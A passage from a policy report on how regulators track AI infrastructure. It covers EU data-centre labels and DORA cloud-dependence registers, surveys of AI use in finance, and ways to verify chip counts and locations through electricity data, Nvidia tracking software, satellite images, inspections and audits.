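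Industry is unhappy with the label for a different reason. On the day the Commission adopted it, the technology trade association CCIA criticised its design in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Geography does affect the grades, since a data centre in Seville needs more cooling than one in Helsinki, so the draft label shows a measure of the local climate beside the grade.

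The Commission could publish each site's energy and water use and keep its server, storage and traffic figures confidential. Neighbours would get most of the information they want, and competitors would learn less about the equipment inside, though they could still get some idea of how busy a site was from its energy use. Italy's national rules already require some publication at company level. Microsoft's *EU Energy Efficiency Datacenter Disclosure* offers a publicly downloadable spreadsheet on the company's Italian data centres.

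## Financial supervisors and dependence on cloud providers

The EU's energy reports name the company that owns a data centre, but not the firms that would stop working if it failed. Financial supervisors want to know which firms those are, and for this purpose it matters little how powerful a firm's AI is. A bank that runs a small fraud detector on one rented server can be as exposed to a cloud outage as a bank with 10,000 accelerators.

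In October 2023, a cooling fault at a single data centre in Singapore disrupted DBS and Citibank, and about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. In November 2026, the European Central Bank warned that a cyber incident at one major technology supplier could affect many euro area banks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). About one in five cyber incidents at those banks had begun at an outside supplier.

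The EU's main tool for tracing these connections is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025.

### DORA's register of information

DORA covers banks, insurers, investment firms, crypto-asset companies and most other regulated financial firms. Any outside company that supplies them with cloud computing, software, data analytics or networks counts as a provider, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. (ICT stands for information and communication technology.)

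Every firm has to keep a register of its contracts with these providers, however small the contract. Groups of companies also keep combined registers, according to Finadium's *ESAs report 6.5% data quality pass rate after DORA dry run*. Firms send their registers to their national supervisor, which passes them on to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets.

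The register is a set of linked tables. These are the most useful fields for finding shared suppliers:

| Field | What the firm enters |
|---|---|
| Provider | name, identification code, country of headquarters and ultimate parent |
| Service | one of 19 types, and the business function it supports |
| Subcontractors | each company in the supply chain and its position, with the direct provider as number 1 |
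| Substitutability | one of four answers, from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable" |
| Countries | where the provider stores the data and where it processes them |

Firms do not report chips, storage capacity, MLOps platforms or the addresses of data centres. None of the 19 service types is specific to AI, so a fraud-detection model and a payroll program could both appear as "software as a service".

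Firms have to fill in the subcontractor field only for services that support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances or interrupt its business. For those services, they list only the subcontractors that the service really depends on. Each firm decides which of its functions qualify.

If the insurer with 256 H100s considers claims handling critical, its register lists the American cloud company as the direct provider and Ireland as the country. If the insurer switched to using a leading AI model over the internet, the register would list the model's developer as the direct provider and the developer's cloud provider as a subcontractor. If that cloud provider were the same American company, the insurer would depend on it as much as before.

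### Ten vendors on one cloud

Suppose ten banks each buy fraud screening from a different AI vendor, and all ten vendors rent their computers from the same provider, Cloud X. If the banks fill in their registers correctly, a supervisor who compares them finds the following.

| Field | What the ten banks enter | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct provider | ten different vendors | no vendor serves more than one bank |
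| Vendor's ultimate parent | ten different companies | no shared owner |
| Service | software as a service, ten times | ten similar purchases |
| Substitutability | easily substitutable, ten times | plenty of alternatives |
| Countries | Ireland 4, Germany 3, Netherlands 3 | data spread across three countries |
| Subcontractor | Cloud X, ten times | one company behind all ten banks |

Only the last row shows the shared dependence. The substitutability answers make the risk look smaller than it is. Each bank correctly reports that it could replace its vendor with one of the other nine, but if Cloud X fails, all ten vendors stop at once.

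Outage records from individual banks would not reveal the problem either. Suppose each bank's screening is down on 1% of days. If the ten vendors fail independently, the chance that all of them are down on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If instead a tenth of each vendor's outages come from Cloud X, all ten are down together on one day in a thousand, or about once every three years. In both cases, each bank has outages on 1% of days.

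Once the supervisor knows about Cloud X, it can use the countries where banks' data are stored to estimate how many banks a failure would affect. A power failure at Cloud X's Irish site might stop only the four banks whose data are there, while a fault in software that all its sites share, such as the login system, could stop all ten.

Real registers are unlikely to be this complete or consistent. Four of the banks might decide that fraud screening is not a critical function and leave out the subcontractor. Two more might trace the chain only as far as the company whose AI model the vendor uses, without finding out where that model runs. The other four might record Cloud X, two under its Irish subsidiary and two under its Luxembourg one. A supervisor who counted names would find two companies serving two banks each, when one company serves all ten. Grouping the subsidiaries by ultimate parent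 would link four of the banks to Cloud X.

### Errors in the registers

The ESAs held a rehearsal in 2024 with 1,039 firms. PostTrade 360's *ESAs quality in registers of information under DORA not out of reach* reports that only 6.5% of the 947 registers officials could analyse passed every check, and that missing mandatory information made up 86% of the errors. European Pensions' *Just 6.5% of DORA dry run registers passed all data quality checks* notes that half of the remaining registers failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. Firms were allowed to submit partial registers, so the results overstated the problem.

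The first official filings followed in spring 2025. EBA's *Observations from testing of RoI reporting to the ESAs* (2025) describes how tests of the reporting system still found faults shortly before the deadline, and how supervisors often had to ask firms for corrected versions. By late April, Luxembourg's financial regulator had seen enough recurring mistakes to publish a guide to them (CSSF, 2025).

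Some of the mistakes were small but serious for this purpose. The sample feedback in EBA's *Explanation of data quality feedback* (2025) lists two missing values and one company identifier that does not exist in the global database. That identifier differs by one digit from the one in the file's name. If a customer's register had a similar error in Cloud X's identifier, anyone matching registers by code would miss that customer.

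CSSF's *Guidance for interpretation and resolution of ESA error messages* (2025) distinguishes errors, which lead the ESAs to reject a register, from warnings, which don't. Problems with company identifiers fall under warnings. Software can find an empty field or an impossible code, but it can't detect a vendor's cloud provider that the bank never mentioned.

AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), from a trade association for banks and other financial-market firms, calls the register one of the hardest parts of DORA because it has so many fields and serves several purposes at once. The complaint is fair for the register as a whole, but cutting the subcontractor field to simplify it would be a mistake, because no other field would have exposed Cloud X. The subcontractor field is probably among the hardest to complete, since a bank has no contract with its vendor's suppliers and has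 to rely on the vendor to name them.

### The list of critical providers

On 18 November 2025 the ESAs used the registers to name the first 19 "critical" providers. The process began with data from the registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The ESAs then assessed which providers were critical and notified them. The providers could object with a reasoned statement before the final decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025).

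DORA's criteria for designating a provider as critical include how badly its failure would affect the financial system, whether firms use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. DORA counts firms that rely on a provider through a subcontractor as well as those that have a contract with it. The European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange are on the list of critical providers, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

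Supervisors knew without a register that banks use Amazon and Microsoft, and so many firms name these companies directly that a few hundred errors would make no difference. The data matter more for a supplier that sells mainly to other suppliers and rarely signs a contract with a bank. Errors in the subcontractor field could keep such a company off the list.

One of the three European Supervisory Authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical provider and can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A provider can be fined for withholding information or obstructing an inspection, but if it rejects a recommendation, it only has to explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the provider temporarily. This threat is least credible for the most important providers, because banks may have no alternative to them.

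Many of the largest cloud providers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. For example, an overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the provider consents and the authorities there don't object.

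OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the ESAs' joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework, but there is no timetable. The framework already covers the big cloud companies, as PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) points out, so supervisors oversee some of the machines that run the developers' models.

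Britain has a separate list. The Treasury named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle subsidiaries as "critical third parties" in July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other suppliers, bringing the total to nine (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). British regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so their oversight doesn't cover Amazon's shopping site. The Bank of England's deputy governor had written in April to reject a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

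### Surveys of AI use

DORA's registers do not show which purchases involve AI, so supervisors also run surveys. The Bank of England carried out the latest British survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published the results on 26 October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey was voluntary, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

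Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rated highly material, where failure would do the most harm, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Only about 7% of all systems had that rating, and the ten firms with the most AI accounted for 43% of the total (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If a few large banks counted their systems differently, these percentages could therefore shift noticeably.

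The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents (Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*). In that survey, the top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of cloud providers named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers (CMS's *BoE/FCA*). The Bank and the FCA caution against comparing the editions too closely, because the respondents and the questions changed. The 2024 figures suggest that firms' choice of AI models was more varied than their choice of clouds, but several of those models may have run on the same cloud, like the ten vendors in the example.

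The largest providers' share of cloud relationships is a poor measure of how many firms would fail together. Suppose ten banks each have contracts with all three big clouds and can switch between them within minutes. The top three have 100% of the relationships, yet the loss of one cloud might not stop any bank. If each bank instead uses only one of the three, and eight use the same one, the top three still have 100%, but the failure of that cloud stops eight banks. To distinguish these cases, supervisors need answers from each firm and some evidence that switching works.

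ESMA's 2025 survey covered the securities sector, including investment firms, fund managers, crypto-asset companies and banks that offer investment services. National supervisors sent out the questionnaire. In Malta, the regulator's circular, *Survey on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Financial Entities* (MFSA, 2025), said firms were "expected to respond" by 29 August 2025 but mentioned no penalty for failing to do so. The questionnaire had four parts, covering the company, its investment in AI, its policies and its specific uses of AI. It included questions on development, security and whether staff could explain a system's results.

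The Maltese regulator planned to give ESMA only aggregate results, which are enough to compare AI use between countries. But if Malta reported that 60% of its firms used an outside supplier and Ireland reported 70%, ESMA could not tell from those figures whether firms in the two countries used the same supplier.

In Dubai's international financial centre, 661 firms (88%) responded to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's June 2025 survey (DFSA (2025)). Participation appears to have been voluntary, since the regulator credits firms' "willingness to share insights". Because so few firms are missing, the results are less likely than the British ones to over-represent enthusiasts.

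Most of the Dubai firms relied on outside developers for their AI, and 60% ran more than nine-tenths of their AI applications in the cloud. Almost all of these used a few global providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft). The DFSA calls this a structural concentration risk. Only 29 firms, however, described AI as critical to any part of their business. A cloud failure in 2025 would have stopped AI tools at many firms but forced few of them to stop serving customers.

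The published accounts of these three surveys don't mention any questions about chips or MLOps platforms, the software firms use to manage their models. The British survey comes closest to asking for a model inventory, since a firm needs some kind of list to report how many AI systems it has and how important each one is. But a supervisor can't learn the name or version of any system from the total.

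### Singapore's proposal to license the operators

Whereas DORA starts with banks and works down to their suppliers, Singapore proposes to start with the suppliers. Its proposed Digital Infrastructure Bill would require major data-centre operators and cloud providers to hold a licence, meet resilience requirements and report incidents. The bill would also create separate rules on data-centre sustainability. The government has opened a public consultation, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore proposes licensing regime for major data centres and cloud providers*.

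A licensed operator would have to report an outage itself, so the government wouldn't depend on banks to work out which subcontractor had failed. Hospitals and shops that use the same operator would benefit too. The regulator could also set standards for cooling and backup power before anything went wrong, whereas a bank that rents a small part of a building has little influence over them.

The operator knows its own customers but not necessarily its customers' customers. Cloud X could give the Singapore government an accurate list of the ten AI vendors, and no bank would be on it. Even the customer reports that the US government proposed for cloud providers in 2024 would have identified only the vendor. Officials would still need something like DORA's register to find out which banks an outage had stopped.

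A licensing scheme for "major" operators also leaves out small ones. That is sensible if small operators serve few customers, but a small data centre could still house the only system that clears a certain kind of payment. Supervisors could find such a supplier in DORA's registers, because firms report which function it supports and how hard it would be to replace.

### Resilience and the behaviour of models

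A supervisor with complete registers can work out how many firms an outage could affect, but not how many would stop operating. DBS and Citibank both had backup data centres in 2023, but neither could fully switch over, DBS because of a network misconfiguration and Citibank because of connection problems. A list of suppliers would have shown neither fault. The register's substitutability field also helps little, because replacing a vendor takes months and most outages last hours. A better test is to switch off the main site at a quiet time, such as a Sunday, and check whether the backup takes over.

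Incident reports show which failures occurred. The first annual report under DORA, from June 2026, covers 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to Pillsbury (2026). Third parties caused a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026). Supervisors could match these incidents with the registers to check whether firms that share a supplier have incidents at the same time. For now the comparison would be rough, because reporting practices differ across the EU, and a country with few reported incidents may simply be reporting fewer of them.

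A model can also do harm while the infrastructure works normally. If one of the ten vendors updates its fraud model, the new version could start blocking legitimate payments to relatives abroad. Cloud X would still be running, the data would still be in Ireland and the contract would be the same, so the bank would have nothing to change in its register. Two banks with identical entries could also get different results from the same vendor. If one blocks payments at a risk score of 60 and the other at 90, the first could block a payment that the second allows. A supervisor would need a sample of blocked payments, the model's test results or customers' complaints to find the problem.

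Banks may also have a limited understanding of the AI models they buy. In the 2026 British survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Among firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

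## Checking what firms report: electricity, chip location and satellite images

Firms supply the information in financial registers, model files and energy reports. An authority can check some of it against evidence the firms don't produce, such as electricity meter readings or satellite images. Malaysia is considering a law that would use electricity data for such checks.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. Companies planning a data centre would have to disclose its operator, location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, citing the Malay Mail, adds that operators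 would report their chip imports and power consumption, and that officials would use the figures to detect chips diverted to countries such as China. As of early December the government appears not to have published a bill, so companies do not yet have to report anything under the proposed law.

The two accounts differ on who would report. A duty that covered only new applications would miss the data centres already running. In Malaysia, 55 of the 117 approved projects were running in November, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

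The announcement followed allegations about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation in the United States. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under US export law extremely seriously and welcomed appropriate scrutiny. Johari had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He said he could not see which law the government would use if the company bought the GPUs for its own use in the data centres. Malaysia's export controls, introduced in 2025, cover the movement of American AI chips, and renting a chip remotely doesn't involve moving it.

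The government has since become more cautious. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on 18 November Johari said operators should comply with the new US rule on chips abroad. After the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on its Entity List, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centres not to host or serve any of them. The trade ministry said that, according to the agency's records, one of the seven was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. The agency therefore already has some information about tenants, but it is unclear how complete.

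### From megawatts to chips

Tom's Hardware sees some merit in using electricity to look for missing chips, but raises two doubts: the power that chips draw in practice varies, and the plan lacks physical audits. The first can be tested with a calculation:

number of chips = facility power × share used by AI servers ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

A building that draws 100 megawatts has about 83 megawatts for its computers if its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total power to the power its computers use, is 1.2. The rest goes to cooling and other overheads. A busy H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The newer B300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts by itself, so a rough allowance for the chip and its share of the server and network is 2.2 kilowatts.

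The table shows how many chips could account for a steady 100 megawatts under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | H100s | B300s |
|---|---|---|
| All AI servers, chips busy, PUE 1.2 | 59,500 | 37,900 |
| All AI servers, each drawing 36% less, PUE 1.2 | 92,600 | 59,500 |
| Half the computing power goes to ordinary servers, chips busy, PUE 1.5 | 23,800 | 15,200 |

The highest estimate is six times the lowest. Knowing the chip model narrows this to a fourfold range. An official also couldn't tell 59,500 busy H100s from 59,500 lightly used B300s, although the B300s could do about 2.5 times as much computing at 16-bit precision. Across the table, combined peak speed ranges from about 2.4 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, so the official couldn't tell whether the site was above the threshold of 10^20 that the United States proposed in 2024.

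The first row is fairly realistic for a site known to be full of busy accelerators. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus as having 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 megawatts in March 2025. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip with everything included, compared with 1.68 for the H100s in the first row.

Malaysian officials would start with a reported number of chips, and checking it would be easier than estimating the number from nothing. If a company reported importing 10,000 H100s, the site should draw about 17 megawatts when all of them are in use. If it drew only 1 megawatt six months later, officials would have a good reason to visit, because the chips might have left the country or might still be in boxes waiting for an electrical transformer.

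Smaller losses are much harder to detect. Suppose a site with 50,000 H100s loses 1,000 of them, more than enough to exceed the US limit on serving Chinese-owned companies. Its power use falls by about 1.7 megawatts out of 84. If hot weather raises the PUE from 1.20 to 1.25, power use rises by 3.5 megawatts, about twice what the missing chips used. Monthly readings might reveal that a building is almost empty, but not that 1,000 chips are missing from a site this large.

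Officials also need to use metered power rather than the power a site has reserved. By August 2026, Malaysian data centre projects had approval for 12.3 gigawatts, while the government expected their maximum demand to reach 8.39 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). At 1.68 kilowatts per chip, the approved supply could run 7.3 million H100s and the forecast demand equals 5 million. Many of the buildings don't exist yet. Operators will have to pay for capacity they commit to but don't use, according to The Star's *Data centres must pay for unused power allocations, says Johari* (2026). That may discourage inflated requests, which would make the reserved figures slightly more useful as evidence.

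Regulators can use electricity data mainly to check whether a site has a large amount of equipment, and roughly how much. A building's meter doesn't identify who owns the chips or separate one tenant's use from another's. Electricity data is also little help with the allegation about Speedmatrix, because chips in Johor draw the same power whether their user is in Kuala Lumpur or at Alibaba's headquarters in Hangzhou.

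### Nvidia's customer lists and tracking software

Nvidia has more direct ways of checking its chips, and it began to use them more forcefully in November 2026. Its new requirements are conditions of doing business with it, not reporting laws, so a cloud provider that refuses them risks losing its supply of chips.

The first requirement is that neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, give Nvidia a list of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates the neocloud any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to The Information, a technology news site. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so its exact terms are unknown.

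A customer list gives evidence about who will use the chips, which a power reading cannot. Nvidia also needs this information to apply its own sales policy. In early November it was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Stan (2026), *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s could have met that condition while renting 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the licensing threshold in the later US rule. Some chip sellers then went further than the law and refused to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting summarised in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

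The list is still self-reported, to a supplier instead of a government. A neocloud may name a reseller without knowing the reseller's customers, or name a company without tracing its ultimate parent. The list also describes planned customers, who may leave after a few months. Nvidia could ask for updates, but none of the published accounts mentions a duty to provide them. It is also unclear whether officials would see the lists unless they asked for them.

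The second requirement is for tracking software. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control office, BIS. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Colossus alone had twice that many chips in March 2025.

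Fleet Intelligence was voluntary when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that this might limit its usefulness against smugglers. By early November 2026, cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join the monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Bloomberg described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia was under considerable pressure by then, and three days after the announcement senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling and sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking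 Committee*).

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's servers and collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory. It can also use cryptography to check a chip's integrity, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. A signed reply from a chip is much better evidence that the chip exists and is switched on than a list of serial numbers, which shows only what the firm wrote down.

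Only some of the chips the tool can monitor have that protection. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) says the service is available for Hopper chips, such as the H100, and for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. But only the two later generations support the signed reports, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites Nvidia through Tech Times. An authority that relied on Fleet Intelligence would therefore have weaker evidence about an H100 than about a Blackwell chip such as the B300.

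Voltgrid News also lists what Nvidia left open, including the start date, the chip models covered and the penalty for refusing. The requirement covers neoclouds outside the United States, so it excludes American cloud companies and firms that buy chips for their own use. The American company that rents 256 H100s to the insurer near Dublin would apparently be excluded. Congress is considering a broader bill, the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips.

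### How delay limits distance

Fleet Intelligence locates a chip by combining data from the servers with communication delay and other technical measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia doesn't explain the method in its announcement.

Delay is useful because signals can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre they cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, the signal has made the journey twice, so:

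greatest possible distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a trusted server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after querying it. The chip is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre, so it could be in Johor or Kuala Lumpur. It could not be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster than those in fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious official would raise the limit to 600 kilometres, still well short of Shenzhen.

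A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away by fibre, which includes Shenzhen. It could also be in Johor, behind a busy network or on a cable that takes a long detour. Every millisecond of delay that the operator can't explain adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A regulator can therefore use a quick reply to rule out that an operator has moved its chips to China, but a slow reply is only a reason to ask questions.

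Several trusted servers can locate a chip more precisely than one, because each reply puts the chip inside a circle around the server that timed it, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Georgetown University's CSET estimates that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to a third-hand account in Voltgrid News. At fibre speed, that distance adds only about a third of a millisecond to the round trip.

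A location estimate with an error of 32 kilometres can still distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen, but it may not show which side of a border a chip is on. Speedmatrix has an office in Iskandar Puteri, a Johor city across a narrow strait from Singapore. Even the most accurate estimate for a chip there could cover parts of both countries, so Malaysian customs officers would sometimes have to visit the site to find out whether the chip has left Malaysia. Delay measurements also can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, which may have different owners and tenants.

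Voltgrid News notes that location data cannot identify the person using a chip. If a customer in Hangzhou runs a job on a GPU in Johor, the software can correctly report Johor. The signed reply also depends on the security of the chip and its software, and Tech Times warns that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites after shipment, which can test both the software's results and the customer's records.

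The checks also burden honest companies. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Location software could save time if officials accepted it in place of some paperwork, but so far it seems to add to the existing checks.

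### Satellite images, permits and chip sales

Outside researchers can estimate some of the same facts without the operator's cooperation. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements. Images taken over several months show when builders finish each hall and install its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the site can handle.

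The estimate depends on details that may not be visible from above. Suppose an image shows 100 cooling units on a roof. If each can remove 2 megawatts of heat and none are spares, the site can cool 200 megawatts of computers. If each removes only 1 megawatt and a fifth are spares, the site can cool 80 megawatts. A permit that names the model of cooling unit could remove much of this uncertainty. The analyst still has to convert megawatts into chips, which involves the same difficulties as the Malaysian calculation.

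Satellite images give good evidence of whether a large site exists, where it is and when it might open. Permits sometimes name the owner, although this may be a subsidiary set up for that one project. Neither source shows which chips are inside or what they are used for. A cluster just large enough to matter under the US export rule could sit inside a shared building and leave no visible trace.

Public datasets also have limited coverage. When Epoch AI launched its project in November 2025, it estimated that the project covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chip companies had delivered worldwide. Pilz and colleagues collected information on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, and estimate that their dataset captured 10–20% of the total performance of AI supercomputers worldwide. The United States had 75% of the performance in the dataset and China had 15%, but these shares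 could be misleading if Chinese companies disclose less about their systems. Pilz and colleagues often calculated missing power figures from the number of chips, so an official could not use those figures to check the chip count.

Sales figures cover far more chips but contain less detail about each one. If a manufacturer earns $60 billion from AI chips in a year at an average price of $30,000 to $40,000, it has sold between 1.5 and 2 million. An outside researcher has to guess the price, but an authority with legal powers could get a nearly exact count by demanding the serial number and first delivery address of every chip.

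Officials can use that count to check whether reports add up across an industry. Suppose a manufacturer delivered 2 million chips to a country and firms there reported a total of 1.7 million. The missing 300,000 might belong to firms below the reporting threshold, be waiting in warehouses or have left the country. Officials couldn't tell which from the total alone, but they could use serial numbers to identify which buyers to ask. As chips pass from a distributor to a server maker and then to a leasing company, the original sales record becomes less reliable for determining who owns them and where they are.

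### Inspections, audits and penalties

An authority can use most of these methods to decide where to look. An inspector on site can then confirm that the chips are there and count them. Malaysia seems to do some of this already, as the trade ministry said that visits to data centres Speedmatrix occupied were routine verification. The country has 55 operating data centres, so a team that visited one a week would need just over a year to see them all.

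Inspectors can check a firm's chip count by examining a random sample. If a firm reports 10,000 chips and 500 of them are missing, an inspector who picks 59 serial numbers at random from the firm's list and asks to see those chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. To find undeclared chips, the inspector picks machines in the data centre and looks for their serial numbers on the list.

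A visit reveals less about owners and users. A rack may carry a tenant's name but not that of the tenant's ultimate parent, and a technician walking past can't see whose job is running. Auditors can find these facts more easily because they examine contracts, invoices, payments and access records. For example, an auditor could discover that a company in Shenzhen pays for 2,000 H100s rented by a Singapore company, which no camera or power meter would detect. Comparing a developer's figures with its cloud provider's is a similar check. Audits take longer than visits, though, and an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient.

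Penalties also affect whether a firm reports honestly. Suppose a data centre earns $15.8 million a year by renting 1,000 H100s at $1.80 an hour each to a customer it is barred from serving, and conceals this from the authority. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $158 million for the firm to expect a loss, ignoring its costs. If better checks raise the chance to 50%, a fine of about $32 million is enough.

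Firms consider more than expected fines. A criminal conviction or the loss of chip supplies could ruin a company, so even a small chance of either may deter it from misreporting. A penalty for false statements requires proof that the firm knew its answer was wrong or was careless. Vague definitions make this hard to prove, because a firm accused of hiding a large cluster can say it honestly counted it as two smaller ones.

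Employees often know things that an outside investigator would take months to establish. A technician may have seen servers leaving the building, and an account manager may know who the real customer is. Employees can provide evidence on any of the reported items, including how the equipment is used. But an authority can't count on getting a tip when it needs one, and an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so officials still need to confirm any tip with records or a visit.

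Legal protection matters because such an employee could easily lose their job. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at AI developers who report serious risks. It would probably not cover a technician at a company that only rents out machines, even though that technician could be the best witness to a false chip count. A reporting law could protect anyone who works at a covered site, including contractors, and give them a confidential way to contact the authority.

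### Combining the checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several forms of verification so that one failure does not undermine the whole system. It covers agreements between countries on AI that uses thousands of advanced chips. Verifying these is more demanding than verifying compliance with a domestic reporting law because the countries may deeply distrust each other. The paper identifies six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblower programmes.

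Combining checks makes a false report more likely to be caught. If three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing it, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. The calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same false statements. For example, three different ways of counting chips will all miss a false statement about the customer, however accurate the counts are. An authority therefore needs both enough checks and checks that cover different items.

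| Method | Existence | Size | Place | Owner | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | large sites | roughly | building only | no | very little |
| Customer lists | no | planned capacity | no | names to investigate | names to investigate |
| Signed location software | yes, if enrolled | enrolled chips | roughly | no | no |
| Satellite images and permits | large sites | roughly | yes | sometimes | no |
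| Sales records | yes | total sold | first delivery | first buyer | no |
| Inspections | yes | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Audits of records | partly | partly | partly | yes | often |
| Whistleblowers | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |

The use column is the weakest, and Baker and colleagues' monitoring devices are meant to strengthen it. In principle, a device attached to a group of chips could confirm that their activity matches what the operator declared, without revealing the customer's model or data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. They also want safeguards against abuse, since a system for observing the world's largest AI projects would give whoever controls it a lot of power.

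A domestic authority in 2026 would find it more practical to run cheap checks on every site and then expensive checks on a few. Malaysia, for example, could reasonably look for chips that had left the country by comparing each site's reported chips with import records and electricity bills, then sending inspectors to the sites with the largest discrepancies. It could also visit some sites at random, so that firms whose figures matched could not assume they would avoid inspection.

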